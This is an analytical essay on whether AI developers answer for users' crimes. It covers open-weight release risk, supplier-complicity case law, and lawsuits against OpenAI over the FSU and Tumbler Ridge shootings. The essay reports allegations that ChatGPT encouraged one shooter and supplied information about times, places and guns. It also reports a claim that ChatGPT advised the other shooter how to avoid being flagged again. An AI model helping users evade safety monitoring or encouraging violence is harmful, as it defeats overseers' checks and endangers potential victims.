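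Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research.

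This is close to what the older chemist told George. It is a serious argument if a less careful company would take Anthropic's place. But any developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and they can't all be right. The argument also justifies continued research better than it justifies any particular launch, since a company can often keep working on a model while it delays the release.

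### Four months of exposure

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Suppose a leading developer is considering publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Suppose also that, while such a model is freely available, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of an attack that would kill 10 million people. That comes to 1,000 expected deaths a month, or 60,000 over five years.

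If another company would publish an equivalent model four months later, the developer's release makes the danger start four months sooner, which adds 4,000 expected deaths rather than 60,000. The excuse is valid for the other 56,000, but 4,000 expected deaths is still a very grave harm. If the worst likely attack would instead kill 100 people, four months would add only 0.04 expected deaths, and the benefits of an early release could easily outweigh that.

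The four months matter even more if people would use them to prepare. Suppose better vaccines and screening will cut the monthly risk by 90 percent from the fifth month on. The remaining 56 months then account for 5,600 expected deaths. Publishing immediately still adds 4,000, which is about 42 percent of the five-year total instead of about 7 percent.

All these figures hold only if the rival does publish. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance it publishes in four months and a 20 percent chance nobody does for five years. A developer that hosted its model could withdraw it after four months if no rival had appeared. Even if its safeguards prevented nothing, it would add only about four months of exposure, apart from any later harm from what users had already learned. A developer that published the weights couldn't withdraw them, so it would add an expected 15.2 months (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 60).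 At 1,000 expected deaths a month, that is 15,200 deaths, compared with about 4,000 for the hosted model.

Epoch's estimate may also be wrong for a particular danger. A rival could match a model's general ability in four months but take much longer to match its knowledge of viruses. Or it could catch up quickly only because it built on the published weights, in which case the release helped create the competitor that the firm cites as its excuse. A developer can least plausibly say that the danger already existed when its open release exceeds the closed frontier. For such releases, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring.

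### Trying to make the excuse untrue

Parfit thought that someone who has done the best he can on his own may still not have done what he ought. He should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could do better by acting together, and he ought to persuade the group to do so if he can. By this standard, a developer that says its rivals would have released anyway should be able to explain how it tried to stop them, because otherwise it is relying on a guess that it had a commercial interest in believing.

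Some leading companies now publicly accept much of this. A July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for coordination on the pace of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment.

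After saying this, both companies would find it harder to argue later that coordination was never worth attempting. But each company can accept evaluators on its own, and neither promised to hold back a particular model. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. A developer that seriously tries to reach an agreement and fails has a better excuse than one that never tried, but it is still responsible for any months of exposure it adds.

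A developer could also promise to withhold a model with a specified dangerous ability for as long as named rivals do the same, with outside evaluators checking. Competition law might require government approval for such a deal. But the developer would give up little if its rivals refused, and if they accepted, none would have to guess what the others would do.

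## When have courts held suppliers answerable for their customers' crimes?

In 2005, a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat, a trader who had sold Iraq a raw material for mustard gas, and rejected a version of the excuse that a competitor would have made the sale anyway. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the presiding judge said van Anraat could not argue that "this would have happened even without his contribution". In most cases against suppliers, though, the main dispute is over what the supplier knew and how closely its help was connected to the crime.

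### What the law means by aiding and abetting

Aiding and abetting, the legal form of complicity, usually means knowingly giving substantial help to someone who commits a wrong. American courts apply a stricter version in criminal cases than in civil ones.

The criminal test for when a supplier is an accomplice to a customer's crime comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni had sold counterfeit notes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey, and prosecutors accused Peoni of helping Dorsey to possess them. Hand's court overturned the conviction because an accomplice must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Peoni had no stake in what happened to the notes once Regno had paid him.

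Taken literally, this test would protect any seller who cares only about the money, but later courts have applied it less strictly. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court accepted that someone who actively joins a crime, knowing fully what it involves, has the necessary intent. The Court explicitly left open the case of a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how he will use it.

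The leading civil case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed a doctor who came home and surprised him. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, never went on the burglaries, but for years she had kept the accounts and handled the paperwork for his sales of stolen goods. A federal appeals court held her liable for the killing. It set three requirements: the person who received the help must have committed a wrong that injured someone, the helper must have been generally aware of playing a part in something illegal, and the helper must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. Hamilton did not need to know that Welch would kill anyone, because violence was a foreseeable result of the kind of crime she helped with.

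### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that supplied the poison gas Zyklon B. The gas was almost entirely prussic acid, and the German army and others used it to kill lice. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the firm was the exclusive agent for the gas east of the River Elbe and also taught customers how to use it. The SS was one of those customers and used the gas to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. The prosecution said that deliveries to Auschwitz had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

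Since the gas had a lawful use, the case depended on what the men knew. The firm's former bookkeeper testified that he had read a report by its owner, Bruno Tesch, on a 1942 meeting with army leaders. By his account, they told Tesch of a plan to kill Jews with prussic acid, and Tesch proposed using the same method as for vermin and offered to train SS men in it. A stenographer testified that Tesch had told her the gas was being used on people, and that he had seemed as shocked as she was.

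Tesch denied all of it. His lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses could not be a war crime. Another defence lawyer said that the size of the orders could not have revealed the murders, because killing insects takes much more gas than killing people.

No direct evidence showed that Karl Weinbacher, Tesch's deputy, knew about the killings. But he ran the firm while Tesch was travelling, for up to 200 days a year, and had access to all its books. The Judge Advocate, who advised the court on the law and summed up the evidence, pointed out that Weinbacher earned a commission on profits, and asked whether he would have watched the figures for the gas. The court seems to have inferred Weinbacher's knowledge from his role in the firm. It convicted both men, and they were hanged.

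The third defendant, Joachim Drosihn, was the firm's senior gassing technician. He admitted seeing things in the camps that were "contrary to human dignity" and said he had reported this to Tesch, but several witnesses said he had nothing to do with the firm's sales. The Judge Advocate told the court that if Drosihn could neither influence the deliveries nor prevent them, he could not be guilty, whatever he knew. The court acquitted him without giving reasons. It may simply have doubted that he knew, but the Judge Advocate's advice fits Pettit's view that responsibility requires control.

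The court sentenced Tesch to death despite his lawyer's plea that the SS would have achieved its aims without him and that he had acted under enormous pressure.

### Why van Anraat was guilty of only one of two crimes

Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with thiodiglycol, a chemical used in dyes and inks, which Iraq turned into mustard gas. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, Saddam Hussein's forces used chemical weapons in the war with Iran and against Kurds in northern Iraq, killing thousands. The trial court found that van Anraat knew Iraq would make poison gas from his deliveries. It convicted him of complicity in war crimes and gave him the maximum sentence of 15 years, but acquitted him of complicity in genocide.

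Genocide requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. The trial court found no proof that van Anraat knew his chemicals would be used for that purpose. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that he had sent them before Iraq used them in its mass attack on Kurdish villagers. So a supplier can know enough to be complicit in one crime but not in a graver crime committed with the same goods. Similarly, a developer that knew a customer was using its model for fraud would not automatically be complicit in murder if the customer also used the model to plan one.

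An appeal court upheld both findings in 2007 and raised the sentence to 17 years, saying that van Anraat was "driven by naked greed". *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* (2008), a journal article, notes that the appeal court's reasons for the genocide acquittal differed significantly from the trial court's. The law blog Opinio Juris, in *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (2007), interpreted the ruling as denying that the campaign against the Kurds was genocide at all. If that interpretation is right, the lesson about knowledge comes mainly from the first trial. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the war-crimes conviction in 2009 but took six months off the sentence because the case had lasted so long. In 2015 a Dutch appeal court confirmed that he must compensate victims of the gas attacks, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

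Van Anraat's profit motive did not protect him, and he could be convicted of war crimes without wanting anyone gassed. Dutch courts have also convicted a supplier whose state of mind was closer to recklessness than to knowledge. Guus Kouwenhoven imported weapons for Charles Taylor, then president of Liberia. According to the Dutch UCALL Blog, the appeal court found that Kouwenhoven knew how violent Taylor's fighters were and had consciously accepted the risk that they would commit war crimes.

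### Three American refusals

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but had done too little to remove its accounts and had recommended its posts and videos through their algorithms.

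The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It applied the test from *Halberstam*, reasoning that the less help someone gave, the more he must have known about the wrong to be liable. The companies had given Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms matched users with content of every kind. The relatives had not alleged that the attacker used the platforms to plan the shooting. The Court found no general duty to cut off customers who used a service for illegal ends. But it left room for liability where a supplier provides an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sells a terrorist group goods that are dangerous enough.

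Mexico's suit against the American gun industry failed too. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, with an exception for companies that break the laws on selling or marketing guns. Mexico argued that this exception applied because seven companies had aided and abetted illegal sales to drug cartels. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Supreme Court unanimously stopped it in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

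Justice Elena Kagan accepted that some dealers sold guns to traffickers and that the makers knew it. But the makers mostly sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the makers had helped with. Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not "an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to keep within the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Mexico had also complained that the makers designed some guns to appeal to the cartels, for example by giving them Spanish names. Kagan answered that law-abiding people bought those guns too.

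Cox Communications, the defendant in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), knew more about individual customers. It provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Music companies hired a firm to detect illegal copying, and over about two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a subscriber's internet address. Cox sent warnings, suspended some accounts, and could terminate a subscriber's service after 13 notices. In that period it terminated only 32 subscribers for copying, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

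On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling against Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. In an earlier case, the makers of file-sharing software were liable on the first ground because they promoted it as a tool for copying music. Sony itself avoided liability on the second ground in the 1980s because people could use its Betamax video recorder to watch television programmes later. Cox had not encouraged copying, and people use internet access for many other things.

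All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, did not accept Thomas's reasoning. She thought that ordinary aiding-and-abetting principles should still apply to copyright, and that Cox was not liable under them either. The majority's test applies to copyright liability, which the Court was reluctant to expand without instructions from Congress, so it does not necessarily govern a case about a company that helped someone commit murder. The law firm Knobbe Martens nevertheless thinks the decision could affect generative AI services.

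### Paying or banking for violent groups

By contrast, courts in three recent cases held large companies answerable. None supplied a weapon, but each dealt repeatedly with an organisation or government that was committing serious crimes.

Chiquita, the American banana company, paid more than $1.7 million to the AUC, a Colombian paramilitary group, between 1997 and 2004. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Chiquita kept paying after the US government had designated the group a terrorist organisation. The company pleaded guilty in a US criminal case in 2007. In June 2024 a Florida jury ordered it to pay $38.3 million to the families of eight people the group had killed.

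According to ABC 17 News' *Chiquita found liable for financing paramilitary group*, the jury found that Chiquita had knowingly given the AUC enough help to create "a foreseeable risk of harm to others". The families therefore did not have to trace a payment to a particular murder, but they did have to show that the AUC had killed their relatives. The jury was not convinced of this for a ninth victim. Chiquita said it had paid under duress to protect its operations, but JURIST's *Chiquita Ordered to Pay $38M for Financing Violent Paramilitary Forces in Colombia* (2024) reports that the jury was not convinced the company had no viable alternative.

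The verdict may be overturned on appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Chiquita Paramilitary Verdict Hangs Over Choice-of-Law Clash* (2026) reported that two appeal judges questioned in January whether the trial judge had instructed the jury correctly. Colombian law governed the case, with Florida's rules filling any gaps, and the judges suspected he had used federal rules instead of Florida's. Chiquita also says the trial court wrongly excluded evidence that witnesses had received payments, according to *Testigos prepago* in the Colombian magazine Semana. The appeal was apparently still undecided in early October 2026.

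In October 2025, a New York jury found the French bank BNP Paribas liable to three refugees from Sudan who had lost their homes and property. The bank had helped finance Sudan's government despite American sanctions. Fortune (2025) reported individual awards of $6.7 million to $7.3 million, and the total was $20.75 million. The case was the first trial among thousands of similar claims. BNP Paribas argued that Sudan had other sources of money and that the bank had not knowingly helped the government commit abuses (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025).

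The trial judge refused to set aside the verdict in January 2026, and BNP Paribas appealed. The bank says on its website, in *Sudan Litigation* (2025), that the judge misunderstood Swiss law, which governed the claims, and excluded evidence that the transactions were lawful in Switzerland and the European Union. The Swiss and American governments have filed briefs in the appeal, which was still pending in August 2026.

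The French cement maker Lafarge kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war by paying armed groups, including Islamic State. In 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and agreed to pay $778 million, according to an AFP report in New Vision (2026). On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism and breaking sanctions. According to the trade publication Global Cement, the payments totalled €5.59 million and the court described them as a "commercial partnership" with Islamic State. The court found that Bruno Lafont, then chief executive, had approved dealing with the groups, and sent him to prison for six years.

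The French court fined Lafarge €1.125 million for financing terrorism, the maximum, and added a customs fine of €4.57 million that the company shares with four former executives. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026) confirms that Lafarge and Lafont have appealed, so the French conviction is not final.

Financing terrorism is a separate offence from complicity in a particular attack, and prosecutors can prove it without showing what the money bought. But in 2021 France's highest court ruled that a company that knowingly paid millions of dollars to a purely criminal organisation could also be complicit in crimes against humanity, even if it was only trying to stay in business. Lafarge faces that charge in a separate case, which the April verdict did not decide.

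Victims of abuses abroad now find it harder to bring such claims in American courts. In June 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit accusing Cisco of supplying surveillance technology that China used to persecute members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that the justices ruled six to three that courts could not create new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that human-rights lawyers had relied on. They also ruled that a separate statute on torture does not cover aiding and abetting. They did not decide whether Cisco had helped persecute anyone. In August an appeals court cited the ruling in striking down a $42 million verdict against CACI, a contractor at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison, according to a press release republished in Isenberg's *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals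 Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026). The Chiquita and BNP Paribas verdicts rest on foreign law, so the Cisco ruling does not automatically defeat them.

### Open markets and known customers

| Case | Knowledge | Specificity of help | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B | The court found that Tesch and Weinbacher knew of the killings | Repeated supply to SS camps | Prosecution did not have to prove a wish to kill | Two men executed, one acquitted |
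| Van Anraat | He knew Iraq would make poison gas, but the trial court found no proof that he knew of a genocide | Repeated sales to one government | Profit | Guilty of complicity in war crimes but not genocide |
| *Twitter v. Taamneh* | The companies knew Islamic State used their platforms | Same service as for everyone | No wish to help the attack | Claim failed |
| *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* | The makers knew some dealers supplied traffickers | Sales mostly through independent distributors | No plausible claim that they wanted the illegal sales | Claim failed |
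| *Cox v. Sony* | Cox knew which accounts had drawn complaints | Ordinary internet access | No intent to promote copying | Cox won |
| Chiquita | It knew it was paying the AUC | Payments to one armed group | Protection, according to Chiquita | $38.3 million verdict, under appeal |
| BNP Paribas | The bank denied knowingly helping with abuses | Banking for one government | Commercial business | $20.75 million verdict, under appeal |
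| Lafarge | Its chief executive approved dealing with the groups | Payments to three armed groups | Keeping its factory open | US guilty plea; French conviction under appeal |

A company that sells a general product on the open market is rarely an accomplice, even when it knows that some buyers will commit crimes. Courts are much more willing to hold a supplier responsible if it keeps dealing with someone it knows is a serious wrongdoer. The case is stronger if the supplier wanted the crime to happen, but several of these defendants seem to have wanted only money or safety. This pattern comes from a small group of cases under different laws, and three of the results against companies could still change on appeal.

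The type of product matters too. In 1940 the US Supreme Court refused to treat suppliers of sugar and yeast as members of a conspiracy just because they knew their customers made illegal alcohol. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the Court upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiring with a small-town doctor who sold morphine illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but the company was sending him at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, about 300 times as much morphine. The justices said that a seller of a restricted and dangerous drug has more reason to suspect unusual orders than a seller of sugar.

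An AI service that monitors accounts falls between selling on the open market and supplying a known customer. At launch, it is like Cox's internet access, available to everyone and mostly used lawfully. The developer's position changes if the model keeps helping a particular customer after staff learn that he is planning a poisoning.

By then the developer may know far more than Cox did. Cox could link illegal copying to a household or a coffee shop, but couldn't tell who had done it or directly control what customers did online. An AI developer can often read and refuse individual requests. A model also gives more specific help than the platforms in *Taamneh* did, because it writes an answer for the person who asked. If the answer contains instructions for making a poison, a court might well compare it to morphine rather than sugar.

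But a developer that can read a conversation may not know what is in it, and an automated warning is weak evidence of a crime. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Its software flags 90 of those 100, but also flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged users are dangerous. If human reviewers clear 99 percent of the harmless users and keep 90 percent of the dangerous ones, 81 dangerous users and about 100 harmless ones remain. The developer would have good reason to look closely at all of them, but it still wouldn't know whether any particular user was planning an attack. A customer who described his target and asked for help would be a much clearer case. The pending suits over ChatGPT raise the related question of what a company must do after it has flagged a user.

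A moderator who sees the danger but has no power to suspend the account is in roughly Drosihn's position. A manager who reads the moderator's report and keeps the account open looks more like Weinbacher, although he may have an innocent explanation, such as a reasonable belief that the customer was writing a novel.

A developer that publishes its model's weights is less likely to learn that a particular user is planning a crime. Aiding-and-abetting law may therefore treat it more leniently than a developer that monitors its users' accounts and sometimes fails to act, even though the second developer can prevent more crimes.

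## Is OpenAI answerable for shootings that users discussed with ChatGPT?

Survivors of two mass shootings and relatives of the dead are suing OpenAI because the accused attackers had talked about violence with ChatGPT. In one case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the user was planning. In the other, its staff had reviewed the user's conversations and banned her account eight months before the attack. According to press reports, no court had decided by early December 2026 whether OpenAI was liable for either shooting.

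### Florida State University, April 2025

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with two murders and seven attempted murders, and he has pleaded not guilty. According to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*, his trial should begin on 8 June 2027, and the state plans to seek the death penalty.

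The Florida Phoenix, a news site, reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, the last from minutes before the shooting, according to Orlando Weekly. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* reports that in the final hours he asked when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that authorities say ChatGPT gave him information about times, places, guns and ammunition.

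In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the men killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court. The claims in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* include gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn. *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026) reports the family's allegations that ChatGPT accepted Ikner's outlook, elaborated on it and asked follow-up questions to keep him talking, and that he took its replies as encouragement.

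OpenAI accepts that ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions, but denies that this makes it responsible. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the chatbot gave factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet" and did not encourage anything illegal (CNA, 2026). He also said that after the shooting the company found an account it believed was Ikner's and gave it to the police without being asked.

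Others have sued too. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reported a claim by Reese Gourley. The complaints in *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these cases. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known Ikner's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reported two further arguments: that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses facts criminally, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reported on 25 November that OpenAI had again asked for dismissal after several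 plaintiffs amended their complaints.

The two sides also disagree about free speech. In *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, Capriel (2026) reported the widow's argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claims. The amendment limits government restrictions on speech, including many lawsuits over it. Publishing facts is normally protected, so the publisher of a campus map would not be liable if a gunman used it. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a man followed it and murdered three people. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it meant to help criminals, whereas OpenAI says it had no such intent. The plaintiffs probably have a better chance challenging ChatGPT's behavior over thousands of messages than arguing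 that it should have withheld particular facts.

### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a member of staff before shooting herself. Another 27 people were injured.

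OpenAI has confirmed that in June 2025 it identified an account connected with her, which it banned for breaking its rules on violence. It did not tell the police about the account at the time. She opened a second account, which the company says it did not discover until after the shooting.

The dispute is mostly about how OpenAI reached that decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some recommended telling the police. Leaders overruled them because they thought the conversations did not meet a "higher threshold". In April 2026 Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

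Seven victims or their families sued OpenAI and Altman that month, and 30 more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and wanted to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The plaintiffs also say that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision. One complaint makes the allegation about Lehane and his staff "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes it but can't yet prove it directly.

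Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) also quotes him denying that the people who make these decisions fail to prioritise safety. Kwon's remarks do not contradict the report that some staff wanted to call the police.

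British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The province wants the company to pay for a new school. Eby had earlier accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported.

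OpenAI wants the American court to dismiss the cases so that courts in British Columbia can hear them. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the shooting involves the province's police, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools. According to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026), the province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's review records, is in the United States. Damages may also be higher there. OpenAI took the opposite position in a copyright dispute with Canadian news publishers, arguing that an American court should decide it. *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had lost that argument on appeal in Ontario. The facts of the two cases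 differ, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but a company's view of where a case belongs depends partly on where it expects to do well.

The plaintiffs have won one important ruling. Global News reported in *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* that a federal judge rejected most of OpenAI's attempt to keep the chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December. Instructions for making weapons and some names will stay hidden. The judge wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. Global News also cites a *Mother Jones* article claiming that ChatGPT advised her, on the second account, how to avoid being flagged again.

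### Florida against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors read Ikner's chat logs. He soon widened it to cover the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the main suspect had used ChatGPT. In June his office said the investigation was continuing, and later press reports mention no charges.

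On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its civil suit accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including to children, while hiding serious risks. A federal judge returned the suit to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

Two weeks later, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the case continues. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* reports that the order would require OpenAI to stop developing models without independent safety mechanisms, keep minors off ChatGPT, stop giving it human attributes and stop advertising it as safe. His filing quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, who said that the company was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable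 level. Christiano was describing a different danger from a chatbot that answers a gunman's questions, so his statement does little to connect OpenAI to the shooting.

Uthmeier has also called for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes. He suggested heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and possibly a suspension of business in Florida. Nobody had drafted the bill when he announced it. He also wants to know what executives knew and intended.

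The table shows the latest step that press reports mention in each matter, as of early December 2026.

| Matter | Where | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Suits over the Florida State shooting | Federal court in Florida | OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the amended claims |
| Tumbler Ridge victims' suits | Federal court in California | Judge ordered release of the chat logs; no reported ruling on moving the cases |
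| British Columbia's suit | Federal court in California | Province opposed a move to Canada in November |
| Florida's criminal investigation | State prosecutors | No reported charges |
| Florida's civil suit | State court | No reported ruling on the September injunction request |
| Florida's proposed corporate penalties | Not yet before legislators | Attorney general proposed them in September |

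### Defective design

Plaintiffs who claim that ChatGPT's design was defective may first have to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI denies. They then usually have to show that OpenAI could reasonably have made it safer and that the defect helped cause their injuries.

They can argue that a safer chatbot would have detected where Ikner's questions were leading and stopped answering. Any one of the questions could come from a student writing an essay about school shootings, but they look very different when asked together shortly before an attack. A system that keeps a record of the conversation can in principle assess them as a group.

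Causation is a serious obstacle. If ChatGPT had refused to say when the campus was busy, Ikner could have found out by looking around. OpenAI's point about public sources is strong against a claim that rests on facts alone. It is much weaker against the claim that months of sympathetic conversation fed his delusions, because public sources don't respond to what a reader tells them. But that claim is hard to prove, since he might have become just as dangerous without the conversations.

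### Failure to warn or report

Lawyers use "failure to warn" for two claims. The first is that OpenAI did not tell the public about ChatGPT's dangers. The second, which matters more in the Tumbler Ridge cases, is that OpenAI did not tell the police about a dangerous person. To prove the second claim, a plaintiff has to show that OpenAI had a duty to act, that a reasonable company would have reported the user, and that a report would probably have prevented the attack.

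American law normally imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case. Prosenjit Poddar had told a psychologist at a university hospital that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to hold Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. According to the family's complaint, the head of psychiatry then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. No one warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

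The court held that when a therapist recognises, or by professional standards should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning them or calling the police.

The plaintiffs allege that at OpenAI, as in *Tarasoff*, the people who assessed the danger wanted to act and their superiors stopped them. The legal similarity is much weaker, because the duty in *Tarasoff* came from the special relationship between therapist and patient. Van Rootselaar's conversations may have been as intimate as therapy, but no OpenAI employee had met her, diagnosed her or agreed to treat her. The plaintiffs would need a court to extend the duty to a company that invites people to confide in its software and employs a team to look for threats.

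Even therapists' duties have limits. In 1980 the same court found that a county had no duty to warn when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and who then did so. California's legislature later confined therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. According to *Mother Jones*, as cited by Global News, OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account for discussing an attack on a famous shopping mall. If so, OpenAI could not have warned her eventual victims, though it could have told the police who she was.

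A Florida appeals court declined in 1991 to impose a *Tarasoff* duty even on psychiatrists, although the state now requires them to report some specific threats. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a man's plan to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver, but did not establish that he had to. The court looked for a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group.

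A plaintiff who establishes a duty still has to prove causation. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that the police would have followed up a report in June 2025, an 80 percent chance that they would then have recognised the danger, and a 70 percent chance that their response would still have been effective eight months later. The chance of all three is about 45 percent, just short of what a civil claim requires. Juries don't multiply probabilities like this, but OpenAI's lawyers can attack every step. The plaintiffs may do better to argue that OpenAI should have caught the second account, because a later report would have given the police fresher evidence and their response would not have had to last as long.

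### Aiding and abetting

The Tumbler Ridge families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting. Under the test from *Taamneh*, they must show that the company knowingly gave the shooter substantial help.

In the Florida State case, no one at OpenAI appears to have known about Ikner until after the shooting. The plaintiffs could argue that ChatGPT had all the information, but it would be a large step for a court to treat what a model processed as something its developer knew.

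The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have much better evidence of knowledge, but it concerns the shooter's first account, which OpenAI's staff knew about and the company shut down. Any later help came through her second account, which OpenAI says it hadn't noticed. Unless the evidence shows that somebody knew about the second account, or that the first gave her important help after staff had understood what she was planning, negligence seems to describe what went wrong better than complicity does.

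### Why the flag matters more than the answers

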